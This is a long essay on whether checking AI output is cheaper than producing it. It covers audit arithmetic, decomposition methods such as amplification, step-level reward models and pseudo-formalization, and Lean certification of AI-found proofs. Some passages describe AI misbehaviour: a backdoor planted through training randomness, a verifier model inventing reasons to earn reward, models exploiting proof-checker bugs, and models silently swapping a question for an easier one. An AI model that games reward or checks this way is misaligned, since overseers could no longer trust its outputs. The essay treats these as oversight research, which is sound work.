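If experts had to rework every answer, supervising an AI system would take as much effort as doing without it. Most plans for human oversight assume that checking a piece of work takes less effort than producing it. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on this difference, also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which people can quickly try out. Visitors can see whether the photos load, but they can't tell from using the site whether it stores passwords safely.

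### The argument that checking is easier

Computer science has a precise version of this idea. Roughly, a problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to the class P if a computer can also find a solution that quickly. For example, a logical formula with 50 true-or-false variables has 2^50, or about a million billion, possible settings, and a blind search for one that makes the formula true might have to try them all. Checking a single setting takes one pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find.

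Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI safety in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to produce most alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend, while people focused on evaluating it. He argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many areas of life. For example, spectators can follow a match they couldn't play in, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the jobs take.

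His most relevant evidence came from academic peer review. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers might spend three hours each on it. Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5% of the time. The reviewers were also judging whether papers deserved a place at the conference, not whether every result in them was right.

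Leike also argued that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, human research would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem could not convince the others. This is a good argument that experts can recognise sound research eventually. It is weaker support for the claim that they can do so quickly, or for a model that writes hundreds of papers at once.

### Three objections

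Critics reply that the comparison with NP is circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so we can't use it to estimate how many other problems are like that. For some problems, producing a solution is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Defenders of the argument answer that a reviewer who can't tell whether a program stops can ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. That is sensible in software, but in research it means rejecting correct work that is hard to follow, such as the two solutions that First Proof's referees called flawless. It also depends on reviewers noticing that they haven't understood. A non-specialist would have had no obvious reason to send back ChatGPT's rejected proof about random heat flow.

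Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. For example, writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is yours. During his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures are the opposite, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Another of his exceptions, nutritional supplements, is closer to expert-only outputs. Buyers can't test supplements without expensive laboratory equipment, and he says the market is often flooded with poor products as a result.

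The second objection is that a checker has to know where to look. Leike gives a hypothetical example from AI safety. Someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will approve the training code. He adds that reviewers can't safely test a program they suspect is malicious by running it, and in that case it may be easier to write the program again than to find the flaw.

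Showing that an output has no errors is harder than showing that it has one. To prove that a logical formula can be made true, it is enough to give one set of values for its variables that works. Nobody knows a method that gives a similarly short proof for every formula that can't be made true. Similarly, a referee can reject a proof in a research paper because of one clear mistake, but has to rule out mistakes everywhere to approve it. Correcting every error that a reviewer reports doesn't show that none are left.

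Human mathematics gives some support to both sides. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had problems, and the version he believed fixed them grew to more than 500 pages. A computer did not verify the whole argument until November 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. The same month, the startup Axiom Math reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. It found them while translating the classification of finite simple groups into computer-checkable form. Expert review had missed these errors over several decades, but the theorem still held.

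There is good evidence that experts can often tell good work from bad with less effort than the work took. But oversight of high-stakes work requires that experts rarely approve anything wrong, and the evidence does not support that stronger claim.

### Cheaper than whose work?

In First Proof's June round, grading took about 12 hours of specialist time per solution, if the referees worked eight-hour days, while the heat-flow problem had taken its three authors four to five weeks. By this rough comparison, checking took much less time than producing a proof by hand, at least when the referees were chosen for their knowledge of the subject and the organisers already had a correct proof.

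ChatGPT's attempt at the same problem cost $11. At $100 an hour, 12 hours of expert time would cost $1,200, about a hundred times as much. An institution that replaces its researchers with a model may still save money after paying for review. But review then becomes the main expense, and little stops a developer from producing far more than anyone can check.

### OpenAI's 372 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields. Leech and colleagues report that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price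 at $100 to $1,000.

At First Proof's rate of 12 hours each, specialists would need about 8,700 hours to read all 722 manuscripts, nearly five years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is probably too low, because First Proof chose problems with known proofs of at most eight pages, whereas one of OpenAI's manuscripts, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long.

OpenAI reduced the burden of checking by supplying Lean certificates for some results, so a computer had already checked every step from the assumptions to a formally written conclusion. Quanta Magazine says about a third of the announced results came with formal proofs. By October 10, Leech and colleagues put the share with complete certificates at 42%, or about 156 problems. For more than 200 others, readers had only the written argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in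 computer science and neighbouring fields, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载"停止与OpenAI合作"倡议* (2026), says that the revisions to 14 other manuscripts ranged from repaired proofs and corrected statements to clearer assumptions and a fix to one outdated citation. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics.

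Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, had been withdrawn. That figure would estimate the error rate only if specialists had carefully read every manuscript, and they had barely begun. On October 7, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, was as well placed as anyone to read one of them, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because she had spent much of her career trying to prove it. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. To find out what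 one central component was for, she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. The certificate made the formal proof easy to check, but it still took a lot of work to understand why the result was true, which someone would need to do to build on it.

The manuscripts also depend on one another. One claims to settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when they wrote. A specialist could find every step of its 62 pages correct and still not know whether the conclusion was true.

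Even with a certificate, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. As of October 10, nobody had done this for the whole release, according to Leech and colleagues. The amount of work varies a lot from problem to problem. The formal statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mismatch. An outside check had also already reproduced the verification.

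A later OpenAI proof shows how much expertise checking can take. A committee of five physicists reviewed the proof, which concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. The physicists also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. They didn't have to check the proof line by line, but only specialists could have recognized that the theorem was too weak.

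The committee had held back OpenAI's material while checking it, which caused much controversy. On November 25 it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it knew of. It still thought a short delay was valuable, but wanted the physics community to set the policy.

There is also a dispute about who should do the checking. The day after the October release, an association of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It called the publication of more than 700 documents at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao shared the statement, according to 金融界. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomed scrutiny and would correct or withdraw faulty papers. OpenAI has also promised to fund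 workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. The complaint about the added work has some force, because OpenAI decides how much to publish and other people do most of the reading.

### Oversight as a matter of cost

Specialists could probably check most of these manuscripts if they had enough time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay from the Alignment Forum community, argues that this is the usual situation. It considers the more important problem to be AIs that take very many actions, each of which a person could understand, but only after an investigation too long to be practical. Discussions of oversight tend instead to imagine an AI whose actions nobody could ever understand. On the essay's view, a good oversight method gives better checking for the same money, or the same checking for less.

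Suppose AI agents submit 1,000 changes to a company's software every day. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would take about 21 people working eight-hour days, and reviewing each for an hour would take 125. The company has to choose how much review each change gets, and that choice determines how well hidden a security flaw must be to get through. The essay calls it implausible that the first highly consequential AI systems will take dangerous actions that would escape a review costing the whole project's budget. But such actions could easily escape the review that a developer would actually pay for.

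If this view is right, developers have more options than it might seem. If large models turn out to learn from fewer examples, a developer could replace many quick ratings with a few expensive ones. The essay also distinguishes between reviewing too few outputs and reviewing them too late. More reviewers would solve the first problem but might not solve the second if each review takes days and an agent is waiting for permission to act.

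The essay concedes that if checking an action would cost more than the entire project, it makes no practical difference whether the check is unaffordable or impossible. Its view is also limited when extra time stops helping. Suppose that after t hours a reviewer has found a given error with probability c(1 − e^(−t/2)), where c is the share of errors that this reviewer could ever find. If c is 1, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in two hours and 95% in six. If c is 0.6, the reviewer finds 57% in six hours and can never find more than 60%. Hiring a specialist can raise c, but no better reviewer is available if all the specialists share a mistaken belief, as physicists once did about the aether.

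### What an audit would cost

If experts catch every error, a developer can show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's outputs are wrong by having them review about 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If exactly 1% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n reviews would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299.

If 1% of outputs contain an error and reviewers catch only half of these errors, they will find one in 0.5% of outputs. The chance of finding none in n reviews is then 0.995^n, which falls below 5% at n = 598. At two hours each, these reviews take about 1,200 expert hours. In general, the number of reviews needed is roughly 3/(p × d), where p is the highest acceptable error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

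| Share of errors caught | Reviews to show below 1% wrong | Expert hours | Reviews to show below 0.1% wrong | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 50% | 598 | 1,196 | 5,990 | 11,980 |
| 15.8% | 1,895 | 3,790 | 18,959 | 37,918 |

The last row uses the rate at which junior clinicians detected false statements in GPT-4o's medical information. As the detection rate d approaches zero, the number of reviews needed grows without limit, so no number of reviews can rule out errors that reviewers can't see.

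These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the reviewers find no errors. A model that is wrong 0.5% of the time meets the 1% standard, but perfect reviewers checking 299 of its outputs would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one error. If the developer planned to tolerate one error, the sample would have to grow to about 475. False alarms would add more work. At the 10% false-alarm rate of the teachers who checked AI ratings of videos, 598 reviews of correct outputs would produce about 60 objections that somebody would have to settle.

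The developer must also know d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. The usual way to estimate it is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, but the model's own errors may be harder to see than the planted ones. If the developer assumes that reviewers catch half the errors but they catch only a quarter, 598 clean reviews show only that the error rate is below 2%. The result also applies to only one model on one kind of task, so a new model needs a new audit.

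### Checking at work

Ordinary workplaces face a smaller version of the difficulty of proving that no errors are left. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an argument about this difficulty, which researchers call the verification burden, from Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology. She argues that people usually know when something they are writing is good enough to stop. When they check AI output, they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so it is less obvious when to stop.

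Wilkins also mentions an analysis that found that workers who check their AI output spend more time on their work than colleagues who don't use AI. A Stanford survey in the same article found that many workers use AI to produce passable-looking reports and memos that make more work for others later. These findings don't establish the article's conclusion that checking cancels out AI's productivity gains, because workers who use AI may have different jobs from those who don't, and the article doesn't compare the hours saved with the hours spent checking on the same task.

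Whether AI saves time depends on how long the check takes compared with doing the job by hand. Suppose a report takes five hours to write by hand. With AI, it takes 15 minutes to give instructions, an hour to check the draft and, three times out of ten, another three hours to repair it. That averages 2.15 hours. If a reliable check took four hours instead of one, the average would rise to 5.15 hours, longer than writing the report by hand. A routine summary may be closer to the first case, and a technical report may be closer to the second if the checker has to read every source.

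A worker who skips the check appears to save 4 hours and 45 minutes. A study that measured only time would count this as AI's largest time saving, even if a colleague later lost a day to an error in the report. To measure the real saving, researchers would also have to record the accuracy of the finished work and the time other people spent correcting it.

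## Can the work be split into parts that are easier to check?

A referee who needs 12 hours to check a whole proof may need only a few minutes to check one lemma, and a non-specialist who can't follow the proof may still be able to check some of its steps. Decomposition is an attempt to take advantage of this.

1. State the claim that the output makes.
2. Break it into sub-claims that would together establish it.
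3. Give each sub-claim to a checker, along with the definitions and earlier results it relies on.
4. Combine the verdicts. The usual rule is to reject the whole argument if any part fails.

Each part can go to a different person or model, so nobody has to understand the whole argument. But somebody still has to judge whether the parts are enough to support the conclusion. Suppose a medical report recommends a drug, and two checkers confirm that the patient has the disease and that the drug treats it. The recommendation could still be dangerous if the patient takes another medicine that reacts badly with the drug, and neither checker had to look for that.

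### Two proposals from 2018

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer or judge alone. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

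At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn to answer only questions that the person can answer unaided. Once it has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. If every question splits into five, six levels produce 15,625 small questions, far more than one person could work through. The paper's main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the model estimate costs, forecast how many people will use each design and look for risks, and the person decides how much each of these should count.

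Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program split the questions into parts. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of splitting, where the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. Answers were slightly less accurate for questions that needed more levels of splitting, because each answer depended on several sub-answers being right. Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

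*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which splits the evaluation of an output into simpler tasks. For example, a user who wants to train a model to write novels first trains assistant models to do simpler jobs, such as summarising the plot and checking the grammar. The user then scores each novel with their help, rather than having to read the whole book. The user trains the novel-writing model on those scores, and that model could then help to evaluate something harder.

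In the tested version of iterated amplification, the model imitates answers a person has put together. A model trained by recursive reward modelling can find answers that nobody would have put together, as long as the user can recognise them as good. This makes the method more powerful but also brings back the selection effect, now for errors that the user and all the assistants miss. The paper leaves open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the model it helps to evaluate.

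### Checking reasoning step by step

Mathematical solutions are a natural place to try decomposition because they already come in steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, using only the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. They then scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct.

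To test the reward model trained on step labels, the researchers generated many solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems and had the model choose one solution per problem. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The two models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a controlled comparison of smaller models. These scores depend only on the final answer, so they don't measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound.

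At research level, almost every label might need a specialist, so later work has tried to do without human labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model judge each step and then predict whether the final answer is right, and rewards only the prediction. A model that judges the steps well should predict better. Training still requires known answers, which proofs lack.

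*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a proof assistant, to label the steps of proofs. A model wrote each step in both English and Lean's formal language. Lean checked the formal version, and the result became the label for the English one. This produced 152,005 labels without human labellers. A small model trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on the human labels from 2023. The test proofs came from the same process as the Lean-labelled training data, which probably raised the first score. The Lean labels gave better results than the human labels on three of four outside tests and worse results on the other.

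However, the "incorrect" labels seemed less reliable than the "correct" ones. Another AI model audited a sample of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A formal step can fail for technical reasons even when the mathematics is correct. The researchers removed the categories of error in which this happened most, but in the two largest categories they kept, the auditor still judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound.

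### The false-alarm problem

False alarms matter more as an argument gets longer, because one is enough to reject the whole argument. If a checker wrongly flags a correct step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, a correct argument of n steps passes with probability (1 − f)^n. With a 2% false alarm rate and 50 steps, that probability is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the checker wrongly rejects the argument about 64% of the time. The table gives the wrongful rejection rate for other lengths and false alarm rates.

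| False alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The teachers who checked AI ratings of videos had a false alarm rate of about 10%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on steps with unusual notation or methods, so some correct arguments would get several and others none. The checker would then reject fewer correct arguments than the table suggests. Ignoring the first flag or two would also reduce these rejections, but a proof with one real error would then pass.

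Lightman and colleagues' scores shrink with length in the same way. If every step has a 98% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a 50-step solution scores 0.36. This matters little when the task is to choose among solutions of similar length, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether a single long proof is correct.

A better remedy is to review each flag before rejecting anything. At a 2% false alarm rate, a correct 50-step argument produces one flag on average, so the second reviewer has little to read. If that reviewer dismisses 90% of false alarms, the false alarm rate drops to 0.2% and the share of correct 50-step arguments rejected falls from 64% to about 10%. The reviewer will also dismiss some real errors. If the first check catches 80% of errors and the reviewer wrongly dismisses a tenth of those, the two steps together catch 72% of errors.

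In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built such a review into the training of a model that lists the problems in a proof and scores the proof. At first, they rewarded the model only for giving a score close to an expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reason. They then added a second model to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The second model's average quality rating for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed equally accurate. The real improvement may be smaller, because the second model also supplied the reward.

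### Pseudo-formalization

Barkallah and colleagues combine splitting with a review of the flags. Formal proofs are easy to check because each statement has only one meaning and each part lists everything it assumes. Their method, pseudo-formalization, gives a proof a similar structure in ordinary mathematical language, so the proof can still cite results that nobody has formalized. An off-the-shelf language model carries out each stage.

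1. Rewrite the proof as a set of self-contained blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. A block may use the conclusions of other blocks, but never in a circle. It may also inherit assumptions from a larger section, such as "let S be a vector space". The model can compare the new version with the original and repair any differences.
2. Check each block separately. The model sees the block, its full premises and the statements of any blocks it uses, which it assumes are correct. It decides whether the proof establishes the conclusion. It also checks that the proof has met the conditions of every result it uses.
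3. Review the reported errors. The model discards harmless objections, such as typos, and gives a verdict at whatever level of strictness the user has chosen.
4. Repeat the process several times, and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

One of the paper's examples is an incorrect solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution shows early on that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. Someone reading a long proof could easily remember the early result as stronger than it was, but the rewritten version gives the checker the result's exact wording.

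To test the method on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues built FirstProofGradingBench from the 16 solutions in First Proof's June round that had a clear verdict. Thirteen of the solutions are flawed, and the benchmark lists 24 distinct errors taken from the referees' reports. A checker gets credit for an error only if it finds the right passage and explains what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5 checked the proofs both ways. It could search the web for cited results but could not visit First Proof's site. The table gives the results of a single run.

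| Method | Referees' errors found | Reported errors that matched a referee's |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |

That is about 16 of the 24 errors instead of 13, with no increase in the share of reports that were wrong. Repeated runs raised the 66% to 71% but hardly changed the result for whole proofs. The three-error difference is encouraging but could easily be partly luck. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and judged which answers matched it. Three correct proofs are too few to show how often the method would reject a good one.

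Larger tests gave similar results. On 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed mistakes, pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors than whole-paper checking and raised fewer other objections. Even so, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. On 200 competition proofs, both found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

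The researchers also removed parts of the method to test which mattered. When they checked the original competition proofs one step at a time, without rewriting them first, the checker raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. It needed about 56 model calls per solution to find as many errors as a single call that read the whole solution. Checking each step without showing the checker the rest of the solution worked even worse. Rewriting a proof and then checking it all in one call worked better than checking the original. Without the review of reported errors, the full method did worse than reading the whole proof. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting the proof to make its assumptions explicit and from reviewing the reported errors, with little coming from splitting alone.

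The rewriting can also hide errors. A model that misunderstands a proof may fix an error without noticing, and every block could then pass even though the original proof is wrong. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write their proofs in blocks from the start.

### Does splitting help people?

The clearest success with human checkers comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. They asked 30 programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Some versions were unchanged, and in others a model had split the code into small functions, each with a description of what it does. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including medallists from programming olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve medium-level problems but rarely hard ones. The table shows the share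 of programs that passed every test after repair.

| | Original program | Split program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts given split programs did slightly better than experts given unsplit ones. They also reached a given level of quality in 12 minutes instead of 40. Splitting programs by a mechanical rule that gave every loop and condition its own function helped less. People were no better than chance at predicting which of two splits would be more useful, while GPT-4 was right 78% of the time after seeing a few examples of past repairs.

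These participants knew that every program was faulty and had some test cases to try. The experiment therefore measured how well they could find and fix an error, but an overseer often has to decide whether there is an error at all. Wen and colleagues also say they did not test the method on subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Splitting might be especially useful for the tangled programs that their approval-trained model wrote.

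An earlier experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020) had mixed results. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a true or false claim about it, supported by sub-claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and none saw the review. At least four people judged each step of 49 such arguments.

The result depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' decisions. A rule chosen afterwards to avoid false approvals accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. A more ordinary rule accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, so the arguments helped. But Ought did not test whether judges would have done as well by reading the whole argument. Two levels of splitting were also not clearly better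 than one.

### What splitting misses

In eight of Ought's nine false approvals, the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was spreading despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic take on history. The opposing expert could only quote the review, so they had no way to point out that the argument had skipped a step.

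Splitting can also remove context that changes what a passage means. In another argument, the words "kids" and "brats" were quoted from a film review as evidence that the film was about high-school activists. Elsewhere, the review described one of the activists as a college graduate, but the judges saw only short extracts.

The compatibility gaps in First Proof, such as the smoothed corners that might not join up, are a mathematical version of the same problem. If each corner gets its own block, every block may be correct even if the corners don't fit together. Pseudo-formalization can catch the gap only if some block states that they fit and the checker requires a justification.

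A consideration that nobody lists is harder to catch, since there is no part to check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* warns that the split must be exhaustive, because training may push any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. It suggests having one model propose a split and another look for omissions. But even a complete list of correct findings can mislead if, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the findings share an assumption and people count them as independent evidence.

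Ordinary prose is harder to split than a proof because it has no natural units. In *Molecular Facts* (2024), different methods split biographies into an average of 20 to 33 claims each. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into basic facts before checking them against a document made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting claims mixed. It adds that a logically sound claim can still mislead if readers infer more than the premises support.

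Some parts need an expert to check them, however small they are. ChatGPT's rejected proof about random heat flow failed because it overstated a theorem it cited. A good split would isolate the question of what that theorem says, but only someone who understood the theorem could answer it. The split could still save the specialist hours of reading routine steps, if whoever assigns the parts recognises which ones need a specialist. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge examines only the part they dispute, so the models determine which part gets checked.

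## What can proof assistants and software tests settle?

A program can check an argument without any knowledge of the subject if the argument is split into small enough steps. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check mathematical proofs this way. The author must write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which every expression has exactly one meaning. In Lean, the work has four stages.

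1. Someone writes the theorem's statement, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that experts have vetted.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof, mostly with short commands called tactics. One tactic, for example, starts a proof by induction.
3. Lean expands these commands into a full proof that spells out every inference.
4. A small program called the kernel checks the full proof. It accepts an inference only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems it has already accepted. A single bad inference is enough for it to reject the proof.

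Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that nobody has to trust a proof's author or the tactics, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Lean's kernel would have caught the error in ChatGPT's rejected proof about random heat flow, which cited a result that holds for almost every starting profile and used it as if it held for all of them. In Lean, "almost every" would be part of the cited theorem's formal conclusion, so the next step would fail. An invented lemma would also fail, because Lean would find nothing by that name. An author can still leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, or add an unproved premise as a new axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Normally, only three standard axioms should appear.

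Proof assistants can't detect silent reformulation. If a model replaces the question with an easier one and proves that correctly, the kernel will accept the proof. A reviewer of a Lean proof can skip the proof itself but must read the statement and the definitions it uses.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

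The statement takes up one line, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In ordinary notation, it is:

If ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, which mathematicians already knew were zeros of the zeta function. The formal statement also excludes 1, because the zeta function has no finite value there but a function in Lean has to return something for every input. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof.

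The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They applied four tests from the mathematics blog Xena:

- Is the statement right? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found an exact match. This ruled out a changed definition hidden somewhere in the 17 million lines.
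- Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports that once the code had compiled, one checker got through about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer. First Proof's referees had needed about 12 hours per proof, and those proofs were far shorter. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that helped to find the proof. This matters little, because ordinary programs did the checking and anyone whose computer has about 50 GB of memory can repeat the fastest check.

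### Could the checker be wrong?

The kernel is small so that people can examine it closely, but it can still have bugs, and Lean's developers published two reports on them in August 2026. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs. The worst kind would let the kernel accept a proof of something false, and a model rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit the bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to.

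The main protection against bugs in a proof checker is to run several checkers written by different people. If a false proof had a 1% chance of passing each of three checkers, and their bugs were unrelated, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three. Checkers that share a bug give less protection.

Breitner also supervised Claude in writing a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, which has a different compiler. De Moura explains that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both compilers. After all these checks, an undetected error in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much less likely than one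 in a long proof that only people have read.

### What a certificate leaves out

The certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. The Lean and Mathlib communities expected mathematicians to explain the proof's new ideas later. The Lean code would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

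This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods that might solve other problems and to see whether the author has credited earlier work. Jiang and colleagues add that a kernel can't determine whether a result is new or important. The physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof found that it failed to credit some earlier work, which no proof checker tests for.

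### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal can overdraw an account. A programmer writes the claim as "for all natural numbers b and w, b − w ≥ 0", where b is the balance and w the withdrawal. Lean accepts a very short proof, since no natural number is less than zero. But a customer who has $2 and withdraws $3 still owes $1. The bank needed a proof that its system refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, which is a claim about the system and is harder to prove.

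Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. Fermat's Last Theorem says that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers, including 0, is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will compile this statement but will not accept any proof of it.

A formal statement that is stronger than intended is less dangerous than one that is weaker, because its proof usually fails and somebody investigates. If the statement is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has an obvious reason to look again.

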